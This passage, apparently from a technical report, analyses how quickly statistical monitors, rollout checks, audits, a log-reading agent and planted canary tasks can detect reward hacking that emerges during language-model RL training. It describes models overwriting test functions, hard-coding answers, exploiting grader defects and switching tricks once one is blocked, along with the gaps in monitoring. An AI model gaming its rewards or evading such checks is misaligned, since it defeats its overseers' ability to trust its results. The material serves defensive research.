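Halme and Koivunen credit Lai with proving that no method can do much better. If a method's average run length is at least A, its delay is at least log A / I, apart from a relative error that vanishes as A grows. Data that are 100 times more likely after a change still occur without one, a hundredth as often. A method that raised alarms at a ratio of 100 would therefore exceed a limit of one false alarm in 4,000 steps. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation of a shift by half a standard deviation, the delay grew linearly with the logarithm of the average run length, and the slope matched 1/I.

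Lai's bound covers a single curve. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove a similar bound for identifying which of several independent streams has changed. They compare a run in which one stream changes with the same run without that change. The other streams look alike in both, so only the changed stream's data can justify flagging it. The leading term of their bound is log(1/α)/I, where α is the permitted error over patience. This term does not include the number of streams because the proof keeps that number fixed while α shrinks toward zero, but the number still matters at the error levels a training team would use.

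### A lasting rise of 0.2

In the worked example, the information per step is 0.205 for a rise of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.31. With a 5% error budget over 200 steps, the threshold for flagging one of the 147 reward curves is 588,000, whose natural logarithm is 13.3. Dividing this logarithm by the information per step gives a delay of about 65 steps, a third of the run.

A team that corrected for the 200 steps but not for the 147 curves would use a threshold of 4,000 and wait about 40 steps. Each curve would have up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the team could expect up to seven per run. Investigating them would take less than four hours, which is little work for catching an exploit 25 steps sooner.

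If the batch of *Nemotron 3 Super* were split equally among its 21 environments, each would get 12.2 groups per step. The information would rise to 1.8 per step and the log threshold would fall to 11.3, so the delay would be about 6 steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts that model's training at 1.2 million rollouts, or about 290 steps at this batch size, so six steps would be 2% of the run.

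In the worked example, the same exploit raises the run average by 0.0014, against a standard error of 0.026. The information per step is 0.0014, so detecting the exploit would take about 6,000 steps, or thirty runs, even with only one curve to test.

Splitting the metrics delays detection far more by thinning the data for each environment than by adding curves to test. If the whole batch came from the exploited environment, the information would be 147 times as large, about 30 per step, and the chart would cross its threshold at the first reading. Spreading the batch over 147 environments multiplies the delay by 147. Testing 147 curves adds log 147, or 5.0, to the threshold of 8.3 that the team needs anyway, which lengthens the delay by 60%. If the same batch were spread over 400 environments, as many as RLVE-Gym contains, the delay would be 190 steps, almost the entire run.

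The table gives the delay in steps for other conditions, all with 147 environments and the corrected threshold. A batch of 512 groups corresponds to the 8,192 rollouts in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, and 900 groups is the most that Zarov and colleagues used.

| Rise in mean reward | r = 0.3, 200 groups | r = 0.5, 200 groups | r = 0.75, 200 groups | r = 0.5, 512 groups | r = 0.5, 900 groups |
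|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 168 | 259 | 374 | 101 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 42 | 65 | 93 | 25 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 16 | 23 | 6 | 4 |

The detection delay depends most on the size of the rise, because halving the rise quadruples the delay. At the starting batch size, an exploit that adds 0.1 would not be flagged before the run ended unless the correlation r between rollouts of a task were low. It also matters when the exploit starts. With a delay of 65 steps, an exploit that appears after step 135 will usually not be flagged before the run ends.

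### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula somewhat overestimates the delay for a well-tuned chart. In the 100-stream simulations by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, the information was 0.125 per step and the stricter threshold was 800,000, so the formula gives 109 steps. That is close to the 104 and 112 steps that e-d-Bonferroni took to flag 80% of the changed streams, but those times include a wait for the slower streams. A finer approximation accounts for the head start that a Shiryaev-Roberts chart gets from adding up all possible starting points. It gives an average of about 82 steps for a single stream and agrees with both simulated times. In the worked example, it gives an average of about 50 steps, with a standard deviation of a little over 20. The chart would flag roughly three quarters of such exploits by step 65.

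That assumes the team designed its chart for the right size of rise. If the chart is designed for a rise of 0.2 and the true rise is 0.12, the delay is about 320 steps, compared with 180 for a chart designed for 0.12. If the true rise is 0.1 or less, the chart has no upward drift, and only a chance run of high readings can trigger it. Underestimating the rise adds little delay. For a true rise of 0.4, the chart designed for 0.2 takes 22 steps, compared with 16 for one designed for 0.4. It is therefore safer to design for a rise near the smallest one that would justify an investigation.

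Errors in the baseline matter just as much. A baseline estimated from 40 earlier steps has a standard error of 0.049. If the estimate is too high by that much, the delay doubles to about 130 steps. An equal error in the other direction shortens the delay to 43 steps but makes false alarms more frequent. Correlation between steps also slows detection. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings, a properly adjusted chart would need close to 200 steps.

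A baseline that keeps moving can prevent detection. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the delay formula to changes that grow or fade. The delay is the time it takes for the information from each step after the change to add up to the log threshold. For a change that fades, this total has to grow faster than the logarithm of time, or detection becomes extremely slow. Suppose a team compares each reading with the average of the previous 60. After a lasting rise of 0.2, the baseline climbs too, and the gap shrinks steadily to zero over 60 steps. The total information never exceeds about 4.1, less than a third of the 13.3 required. To reach the threshold, the window would have to cover nearly 200 steps. A team therefore has to freeze the baseline at some date and allow for ordinary learning after it, using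 a forecast or a comparison with similar environments.

The formula also does not apply to very short delays. A chart cannot detect an exploit in less than one step, and with only a few groups, the scores are far from normally distributed.

### Exploits that start out rare

An exploit usually starts with a few rollouts, although it is convenient to assume a sudden, lasting rise. If 0.1% of an environment's rollouts use the exploit, the worked example, at 21.8 rollouts per step, produces one such rollout every 46 steps on average. The chance of at least one in the first 46 steps is only 63%, and it takes about 138 steps for that chance to reach 95%.

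The wait is longer if the exploit works on only a few tasks. Suppose it works on 1% of tasks, and 10% of the rollouts on those tasks find it. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the rollouts that find it are concentrated in fewer groups, so the average wait for the first one is about 90 steps.

The reward curve reveals a rare exploit too slowly to be useful. If exploiting rollouts always pass and honest ones pass half the time, an exploit used in 2% of rollouts raises the mean reward by 0.01. By the delay formula, detecting that increase on the chart would take about 26,000 steps. But the environment produces an exploiting rollout every 2.3 steps on average, and anyone reading the rollouts could recognise it if they understood the trick.

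Finding none also gives some information. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no exploit in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that is about

p ≤ 3/n

because log 20 is almost exactly 3. One step's 22 rollouts without an exploit therefore exclude only rates above 13%. Twenty clean steps exclude rates above 0.7%, and a clean run of 200 steps excludes rates above 0.07%. For all 147 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the 3 has to become log 2,940, or 8.0, so twenty clean steps then exclude only rates above 1.8%.

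These limits assume that the reader recognises every exploit and that rollouts are independent. In the worst case, each task is either always or never exploited, so the limits depend only on the number of groups. Twenty steps supply 27 groups, which is enough to exclude rates above about 10%. The limits also describe the average rate over the steps sampled. They are a poor guide to the next twenty steps, because a single successful rollout in a failing group can start the exploit spreading.

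### Measured onsets

*SimHack* has the largest collection of runs for measuring how quickly a rare exploit takes over, with 325 runs under 33 training recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. The models are two small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and all the tasks are LeetCode programming problems. Most runs contain a loophole that lets the model write the function that tests its own code. In the rest, the model can pass by hard-coding the examples shown in the problem. Onset is again the point at which half of the sampled rollouts contain a hack.

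Onset varies considerably between runs with the same recipe. When the researchers used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same recipe, the error averaged 24%. It was 9% for a recipe that puts easy problems first and 45% for one that leaves the most hackable problems until last. For one recipe with a low learning rate the error was zero, probably because its runs never reached one half and so were all assigned the last step as their onset. The 24% average suggests that single runs scatter around the median by roughly 40%, so a team could not use an earlier run to decide when to start watching.

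The training recipe has a larger effect on when hacking begins. Four problem orders that the researchers designed with their simulator delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary orders. More rollouts per problem made hacking begin earlier, as expected if the model first has to find the exploit by chance. A high rate of hacking before training did not reliably predict an early onset.

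*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of runs. Its setup, CHERRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter model whose answers another language model scores against a rubric. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a planted feature, such as praise for itself. The logs record the two scores separately, so the researchers can see when the model starts exploiting the bonus. They use this to test an agent that reads training logs.

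CHERRL defines the onset of an exploit using the average gap between the rewarded score and the clean score, and the share of answers with the planted feature among those with a rewarded score of at least 0.99. The researchers smooth both measurements over five steps and find the first step where both exceed their thresholds. They repeat this for 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They take the most frequent step as the onset and use the earliest and latest steps as its range.

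| Planted preference | Dataset | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Specific words | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Specific words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Rigid three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

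HealthBench contains medical questions, and VerInstruct tests whether a model follows instructions. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature was already associated with success. Wang and colleagues conclude that entanglement with the real task makes an exploit easier to discover. Six runs are weak evidence for this, and the size of the bonus also matters. For specific words on HealthBench, increasing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70, although the odds ratio hardly changed. In two further settings, no hacking appeared during training.

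CHERRL dates the onset much earlier in an exploit's spread than SimHack does, so their step numbers are not comparable. Both studies also use small models on one type of task at a time, and every rollout comes from the environment that contains the loophole. In SimHack's default recipe, that environment gets 256 rollouts per step, about 12 times as many as an environment gets in the worked example.

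### Growth during the delay

After the onset, growth was fast in most of the CHERRL runs. In the HealthBench run with specific words, the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature was 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The log-odds, log(h/(1 − h)) for a share of h, rose by about 0.1 per step throughout. The rigid format was the exception, taking 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it succeeded in 66% of attempts for the format and at least 95% for the others, so the format may have spread slowly because the model was less able to produce it.

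A delay of 65 steps is long compared with the faster run. Suppose an exploit in one environment of the worked example grows at that run's rate, starting from 0.1% of rollouts, and exploiting rollouts always pass while the others pass half the time. When a fraction h of rollouts exploit, the mean reward is h/2 higher and the information per step is h²/(8s²). The cumulative total reaches 13.3 about 86 steps after the start, when h is about 85% and the exploit has nearly finished spreading. A chart designed for a constant rise of 0.2 would cross its threshold about four steps later.

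If the whole batch came from that environment, the chart would cross at a share of 9%, after 46 steps. Reducing the data by a factor of 147 adds about 40 steps here, whereas it multiplies the delay by 147 when the rise is constant. Liang and colleagues show more generally that when a change grows exponentially, the delay increases only with the logarithm of the noise variance, because a growing exploit soon becomes large enough to stand out from almost any noise. The added delay still matters to a training team, because the exploit grows from 9% to 85% of the environment's rollouts during those steps.

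The chart flags a slow-growing exploit later than a fast-growing one, but the exploit is smaller when flagged. If an exploit grew at the same rate as the rigid format, the chart would cross its threshold about 160 steps after the exploit reached 20%, when its share would be about 31%.

### Thin sampling and slow learning

These estimates assume that an exploit spreads as fast in a thinly sampled environment as in one that fills the batch. That may not hold, because an environment that supplies 1/147 of the rollouts also supplies roughly 1/147 of the training signal, so the model should learn its exploit more slowly by the same factor. In that case, delay in samples would matter more than delay in steps. Detecting a lasting rise of 0.2 takes about 1,400 of the environment's own rollouts in the worked example and 1,200 in a run like that of Nemotron 3 Super. The difference comes entirely from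 the logarithm of the number of curves.

Mathematically, the argument holds if thinning divides both the information and the growth rate by 147, because the two effects then cancel. The chart would cross its threshold when the exploit had reached 11% of rollouts, close to the 9% for an undivided batch. At that growth rate, the exploit would take about 7,100 steps to grow from 0.1% to 11%, so it would stay rare throughout a 200-step run.

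The weak assumption is that the model learns an exploit only from the environment in question. All environments train the same weights, so an exploit learned in one can spread to another. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA mixes environments so that every update reflects the whole range of tasks. In the *SimHack* simulator, rewarding a hack on one problem raises the chance of hacking on others. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the median onset of hacking for new recipes with the larger model to within 11% on average. This result is consistent with hacking spreading between problems, although all the problems share the same loophole.

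Evidence from separate tasks is stronger. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trains models in an environment with a loophole and then tests them on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Qwen3-8B hacked in 3% of cases there after an initial stage of training on examples and in 17% after reinforcement learning. It was never reinforced on HumanEval, so by the sampling argument the rate should not have changed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between less similar behaviours. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user, from 36% to 59%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4% to 28%. The trained model in that study is an adversary built to find exploits, so an ordinary training run may show less transfer.

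The optimiser can also weaken the argument. Many runs, including those in *SimHack*, use a version of Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A weight that gets gradients from only one environment can therefore move almost as fast in a mixed batch as in a batch from that environment alone. Few weights in a language model are like this, so Adam probably weakens the argument only partly.

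How far the argument holds therefore depends on how many environments reward the same behaviour. The table is based on the assumptions that an exploit's growth rate is proportional to that number and that an exploit rewarded in every environment grows as fast as in the faster CHERRL run. The last two columns are for a single environment's curve.

| Environments that reward the exploit | Rise in log-odds per step | Share of rollouts when the chart crosses | Steps since a share of 0.1% |
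|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 11% | 7,100 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 33% | 910 |
| 60 | 0.041 | 66% | 190 |
| 147 | 0.1 | 85% | 86 |

A lookup table for one C compiler task belongs in the first row. The habit of searching tool results for the reference answer is closer to the third, because Zarov and colleagues found answers leaked this way in 60 environments. The team therefore has plenty of time to detect an exploit that depends on one grader, but a general habit can dominate an environment before it shows up in that environment's own curve.

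The run average is useful again, however, for detecting the general habit. With 60 environments affected, it would cross its threshold when the exploit had reached only 14% of their rollouts, about 60 steps before the curves for individual environments crossed theirs. By then the exploit would have raised the run average by 0.03. Ordinary learning at 0.0005 per step adds the same amount in 60 steps, so the team would also need a good forecast of how fast the run should be improving to tell the two apart.

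## Getting more evidence about each environment

A team can shorten the 65-step delay in the worked example by lowering the threshold or by collecting more information per step. The delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so halving the threshold saves only about three steps, while doubling the information per step saves more than thirty. The large savings therefore come from pooling similar environments, generating extra rollouts, or measuring something more informative than the reward.

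### Testing families of environments

Suppose the 147 environments form 15 families of about ten, each sharing a grader or a tool, and an exploit raises the pass rate by 0.2 in every member of one family. The family's average reward has a standard error of about 0.10 per step, compared with 0.31 for a single member, so the family average gives ten times as much information per step. Testing only 15 curves also lowers the threshold from 588,000 to 60,000. With both changes, the detection delay is between five and six steps.

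If the exploit works in only one of the ten environments, the family average rises by 0.02, and detection takes more than 500 steps. Detection is faster with the family curve than with an affected environment's own curve once the exploit works in at least three of the ten.

A team can test the families first and then test only the members of a flagged family. If it splits the 5% error allowance evenly between the two stages, and only one family is affected, a member's curve has to reach 80,000 instead of 588,000, so the team can name the environment about ten steps sooner. But an exploit confined to one environment rarely gets its family flagged, so the second stage usually doesn't begin.

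The team can avoid this problem by averaging the family curve's e-detector with the mean of its ten members' e-detectors and flagging the family when the result passes 60,000. An exploit shared by all ten environments still takes about six steps to detect, and the delay for an exploit in a single environment grows only from 65 to 68 steps. The flag identifies only the family, but a few rollouts from each member should show which environments have the exploit.

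Families should group environments by how their graders work, because similar defects appear in unrelated subjects. Zarov and colleagues fixed 16 environments where a constant or trivial answer earned much of the score, including a graphics task, an interpreter and several regression problems. But on a pooled curve, a real improvement in using a common tool looks the same as a shared exploit.

### Alarms for the whole run

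Some methods combine the evidence from all the curves into one alarm that doesn't name the affected curve. Mei's method, published in 2010, adds up the CUSUM charts of all the streams. Xie and Siegmund's, from 2013, assumes that a change affects each stream with a small probability p. For every possible starting step, it adds up

log(1 − p + p × exp(E))

over the streams, where E is the log evidence for a change in one stream. With p = 0.1, strong evidence counts almost in full, minus about 2.3, while weak evidence hardly counts. Chan's method, from 2017, plays down weak evidence in a similar way.

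Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these alarms with e-d-BH, which, unlike them, flags individual streams. They simulated 50 streams and set every threshold for an average run length of about 1,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps from the change to the first alarm, with the size of each shift measured in standard deviations.

| Method | 5 streams shift by 0.4 | 25 streams shift by 0.4 | 5 streams shift by 0.75 | 25 streams shift by 0.75 |
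|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 43.6 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Mei | 37.2 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund | 33.9 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Chan | 43.7 | 8.8 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

The global alarms were about three times as fast when half the streams changed, but they saved at most ten steps when a tenth changed. The comparison slightly favors two of them, Xie and Siegmund's and Chan's, because they raised an alarm before the change in about 9% of runs with 25 small shifts, compared with 2.6% for e-d-BH.

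The best global alarm depends on how many streams change. In simulations with 100 streams, Halme and Koivunen held the total information fixed and varied the number of affected streams. Methods that play down weak evidence were fastest when only one stream changed. As more streams changed, a method that estimates the shifts with the James-Stein estimator became more competitive. Shrinkage can therefore help detect widespread changes when the alarm doesn't have to name the streams.

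In the worked example, global alarms help in only a narrow range of cases. By a rough calculation, Mei's sum would need a margin of about 40 above its usual level to keep the average run length near 4,000 steps. If one environment has an exploit that adds 0.2, noise in the other 146 charts delays the sum's alarm to well over 100 steps. If ten unrelated environments have such an exploit, the sum takes just under 20 steps to raise an alarm. The run average would take about 60, but the first of the ten individual charts would cross its threshold after about 25 and show which environment had changed. If 60 environments are affected, the run average is as fast as the sum. Adding the sum would therefore give a team that already monitors the run average and the individual curves only a few steps' earlier warning, mainly when between ten and thirty environments change.

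Adding up many charts also adds up the small errors in their baselines. If ordinary learning lifts every environment 0.05 above its baseline, a typical chart rises by only about one unit, but the sum rises by about 140, which would set off the alarm even without an exploit.

### Extra rollouts for suspicious environments

Engineers who can't read every sensor at once have studied how to choose which ones to read. A simple rule, which Halme and Koivunen trace to Dragalin, is to read one sensor until its CUSUM chart either reaches the threshold or falls back to zero, and to move to the next sensor if it falls to zero. This rule is close to optimal when only one sensor can be read at a time. When several can be read at once, the monitor can read those whose charts are highest.

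If the monitor reads only the streams with the highest chart values, it can get stuck on a few of them. One remedy is to add a small bonus to each unread stream's chart at every step, so that every stream is eventually read. Another is to pick streams at random, in proportion to the probability that they have changed. A third is to reserve fixed times for checking streams at random.

Suppose the team in the worked example generates 40 extra groups per step and gives four to each of the ten environments with the highest CUSUM values. An exploited environment takes about 11 steps to enter the top ten, when its CUSUM is about 2.3. From then on it receives four times as much data, and its CUSUM crosses the threshold about 14 steps later. This reduces the total delay from 65 steps to 25 and requires 20% more rollouts. Spreading the same 40 groups evenly would reduce the delay only to 54 steps.

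Extra rollouts, unlike extra sensor readings, can also train the model. Training on them would quadruple the training signal from the environment where an exploit may be spreading, so the team should use them for monitoring and leave them out of the weight updates.

Samplers built for training can also collect less data on tasks that have an exploit. Within each Avalon environment, Zarov and colleagues' sampler favours tasks with large advantages in recent groups. If every rollout passes a task, its advantages are zero, so a task with an exploit that always works drops to the bottom of the ranking. The sampler limits this problem by reserving 5% of its weight for tasks it has not drawn for a long time.

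A minimum quota of one group per environment per step prevents gaps in the curves, but it uses 147 of the 200 groups, leaving 53 for the sampler to distribute. In an environment that receives only its quota, detecting a rise of 0.2 still takes 88 steps. Detecting it within 20 steps in every environment would take 4.4 groups per environment per step, or about 650 groups per step overall, more than three times the starting batch.

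### A fixed set of probe tasks

A probe used only for monitoring can run one rollout on each of 16 tasks. This provides 16 independent rollouts, compared with the equivalent of 1.9 from a training group. Running the probe in all 147 environments every tenth step would add 7% to the number of rollouts and reduce the delay from 65 steps to about 40.

Using the same 16 tasks every time reduces it further, to about 29 steps, because differences in difficulty no longer add noise. This assumes the team has already measured the baseline for those tasks with repeated probes. The team also has to keep the tasks out of training, or the model's scores may rise simply because it has practised them.

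However, a fixed set covers few tasks. If an exploit works on 1% of an environment's tasks, a random set of 16 has an 85% chance of containing none of them. The method in *SimHack* could help choose the set, since it identifies, before the run begins, which training prompts contribute most to hacking. The time needed for a probe rollout also varies between environments, and can range from seconds in an arithmetic environment to several hours in one like Avalon's.

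### Checks on individual rollouts

A check that looks for the exploit itself can give far more information than the reward. Suppose 5% of an environment's rollouts use an exploit that raises their expected reward from 0.5 to 1. The mean reward rises by 0.025, and one independent rollout gives about 0.00125 nats, the unit for evidence in natural logarithms. Now suppose a check fires on every exploiting rollout and on 0.1% of honest ones. If f is the rate at which it fires before the exploit appears and q the rate afterwards, the information per rollout is

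q log(q/f) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − f))

With f = 0.001 and q = 0.051, this comes to 0.15 nats, about 120 times as much as the reward gives.

The advantage depends on how rarely the check fires on honest rollouts. The table gives the delay at the usual threshold of 588,000 in two cases. In the first, all 21.8 rollouts per step are independent. In the second, exploiting rollouts cluster on certain tasks as strongly as passes do, so each step provides only as much evidence as 2.6 independent rollouts.

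| False-positive rate | Information per independent rollout | Delay in steps, independent rollouts | Delay in steps, clustered rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 4 | 34 |
| 1% | 0.058 | 11 | 90 |
| 5% | 0.019 | 32 | 280 |
| 20% | 0.0048 | 130 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 0.00125 | 490 | 4,200 |

The last row matches the reward curve exactly. A passing grade is in effect a check that flags every exploiting rollout and half of the honest ones.

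Missing some exploits matters less than flagging honest work. If the check catches only half of the exploiting rollouts but keeps its 0.1% false-positive rate, it still gives 0.06 nats, about the same as a check that catches every exploiting rollout but has a 1% false-positive rate.

The team also needs an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 0.2% and the team assumes 0.1%, the evidence factor for a step of honest rollouts has an expected value of almost 3 instead of 1, which soon uses up the threshold's margin. Measuring a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of honest rollouts, and the rate can differ between environments. It can also change during training, which is why *hacktrace* (2026), a study of trained detectors for hacking in code, tracks detection quality as the model changes.

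The same study separates attempting a shortcut from succeeding at it, where success means that the code passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Counting attempts gives earlier evidence. If 5% of rollouts contain an attempt but only a tenth of the attempts succeed, checking for attempts gives 0.15 nats per rollout, while checking for successes gives 0.006.

Attempted hacks also matter for training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes ten runs in which a perfect monitor removed every successful hack from the training data, yet hacking still emerged in four. The monitor left in rollouts where the model overwrote the test function but either failed anyway or also solved the problem correctly, so training could still reinforce the attempt.

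A second, stricter grader is a more general check, since a difference between the two scores can reveal a trick nobody has described. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses this difference in experiments on coding problems. Many of the differences came from ordinary bugs, not tricks, that the weaker grader's tests missed, so this signal can have a high false-positive rate.

Most checks detect only a particular trick. When Zarov and colleagues blocked one way of getting the answers, the model often found another. A check for the old method would then have stopped flagging anything, even though the model was still cheating.

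### Audits during the Avalon run

Zarov and colleagues audited rollouts every one to three days to find tricks that no check covered. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, which is equivalent to three to 31 training steps at the starting batch size.

They extracted the tool results, rewards and errors from every session. Then they searched this data for suspicious patterns, such as attempts to read the grader's files or fetch code from outside, and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work from the model's edits and examined what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

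Checking the highest-scoring sessions in each environment is an efficient way to find some exploits. A round of 10,000 sessions includes about 68 per environment. If 5% of sessions use an exploit that outscores all honest work, the top three will include it 97% of the time, compared with 14% for three random sessions. The advantage is much smaller with pass-or-fail rewards because exploits tie with honest passes, so three random passing sessions would include the exploit only about 26% of the time. Searching for score clusters can find exploits that this method misses, such as a constant answer, which may earn a middling score that never reaches the top three.

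The audits found leaked answers, trivial outputs that earned high scores, and programs that handed the work to existing software. They also found faults that were not exploits, including wrong grades or broken tasks in 34 environments. Over the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environments. Many types of fault appeared in rollouts before anyone noticed them in the code. Some of the new safeguards rejected legitimate programs and also needed fixes.

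This is good evidence that reading rollouts finds real exploits, but it doesn't show how many the audits missed. Reading three sessions from each of 147 environments also means reading 441 sessions per round, which would take one person about 220 hours at half an hour per session. An audit at this scale needs software to do most of the reading.

### An agent that reads training logs

Wang and colleagues tested such software on the six CHERRL runs in which the model learned to exploit a planted preference. Their agent receives the scoring rubric and each rollout's step, prompt, answer and visible score, but not the clean score or the bonus for the planted feature. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature the model is exploiting, measures how common that feature is at several steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

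The table compares the agent with general coding agents and with simpler monitors that judge three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The total error is the sum of the distances from the known onsets. The next column counts only errors outside the range of plausible onsets.

| Method | Total error in steps | Steps outside the range | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 | $0.05 |
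| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 in three runs | 172 | 3 | $0.003 |
| Step-by-step monitor with scores | 300 in three runs | 255 | 3 | $0.003 |

In five runs, the agent's estimate was between 4 and 16 steps from the known onset. In the other run, where the model slowly adopted a rigid format, the estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range. The coding agent using the same underlying model made larger errors, so the search procedure seems to help. An answer full of polite phrases may look harmless on its own. The habit becomes obvious only when the answer is compared with earlier ones, which the step-by-step monitors don't do.

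The agent was better at identifying when an exploit began than at describing it. In the run that rewarded polite or blessing phrases, its estimate of the onset was only seven steps late, but it described the exploit as padding with commentary about the answer. An engineer would still need to read the rollouts before fixing the grader.

The test was also easier than live monitoring, because the agent had the log of the whole run and could use answers from long after the onset to work out what to look for. In an exploratory trial with a different model, the agent compared only the first and last steps and reported an onset at step 631 when the actual onset was at step 116. All six runs contained an exploit, so the test didn't measure false alarms. Checking each of the worked example's 147 environments would cost about $7 at the prices in the test, but a 5% false alarm rate per environment would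 produce about seven false reports per round of checks.

### Deliberately exploitable tasks

A team can also place the model in tasks with known loopholes and count how often the model uses them. EleutherAI calls such tasks canaries and has built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own defective grader, and a secure grader shows whether the solution was legitimate.

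Some evidence suggests that results on tasks of this kind change with training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, on identical tasks that require several steps and tools. R1-Zero hacked substantially more often. This supports using such tasks to compare models, but it doesn't show how early in a run the tasks would reveal a new habit.

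Canaries are most useful if a model that learns one exploit also becomes more likely to use others. EleutherAI tested whether this happens by fine-tuning models on examples of 13 exploit types and then giving them problems with 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both used about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS used about 25% and Qwen used fewer than 5%.

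The difference greatly affects how many rollouts a team needs. Suppose a model exploits canaries 1% of the time before it learns to hack, and the team uses a single chart with a threshold of 4,000. If the rate rises to 25%, detecting the change takes about 14 independent rollouts. If it rises only to 5%, detection takes about 200. A model that learns an exploit in one environment and never uses anything similar elsewhere would not trigger the alarm.

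A shared set of canaries also doesn't show where the model learned the habit. Planting one exploitable task in each environment would tie the signal more closely to that environment. Running each of these tasks once per step would add less than 5% to the rollouts in the worked example. They would have to be excluded from the weight updates, because training on them would reward the behaviour they are meant to reveal.
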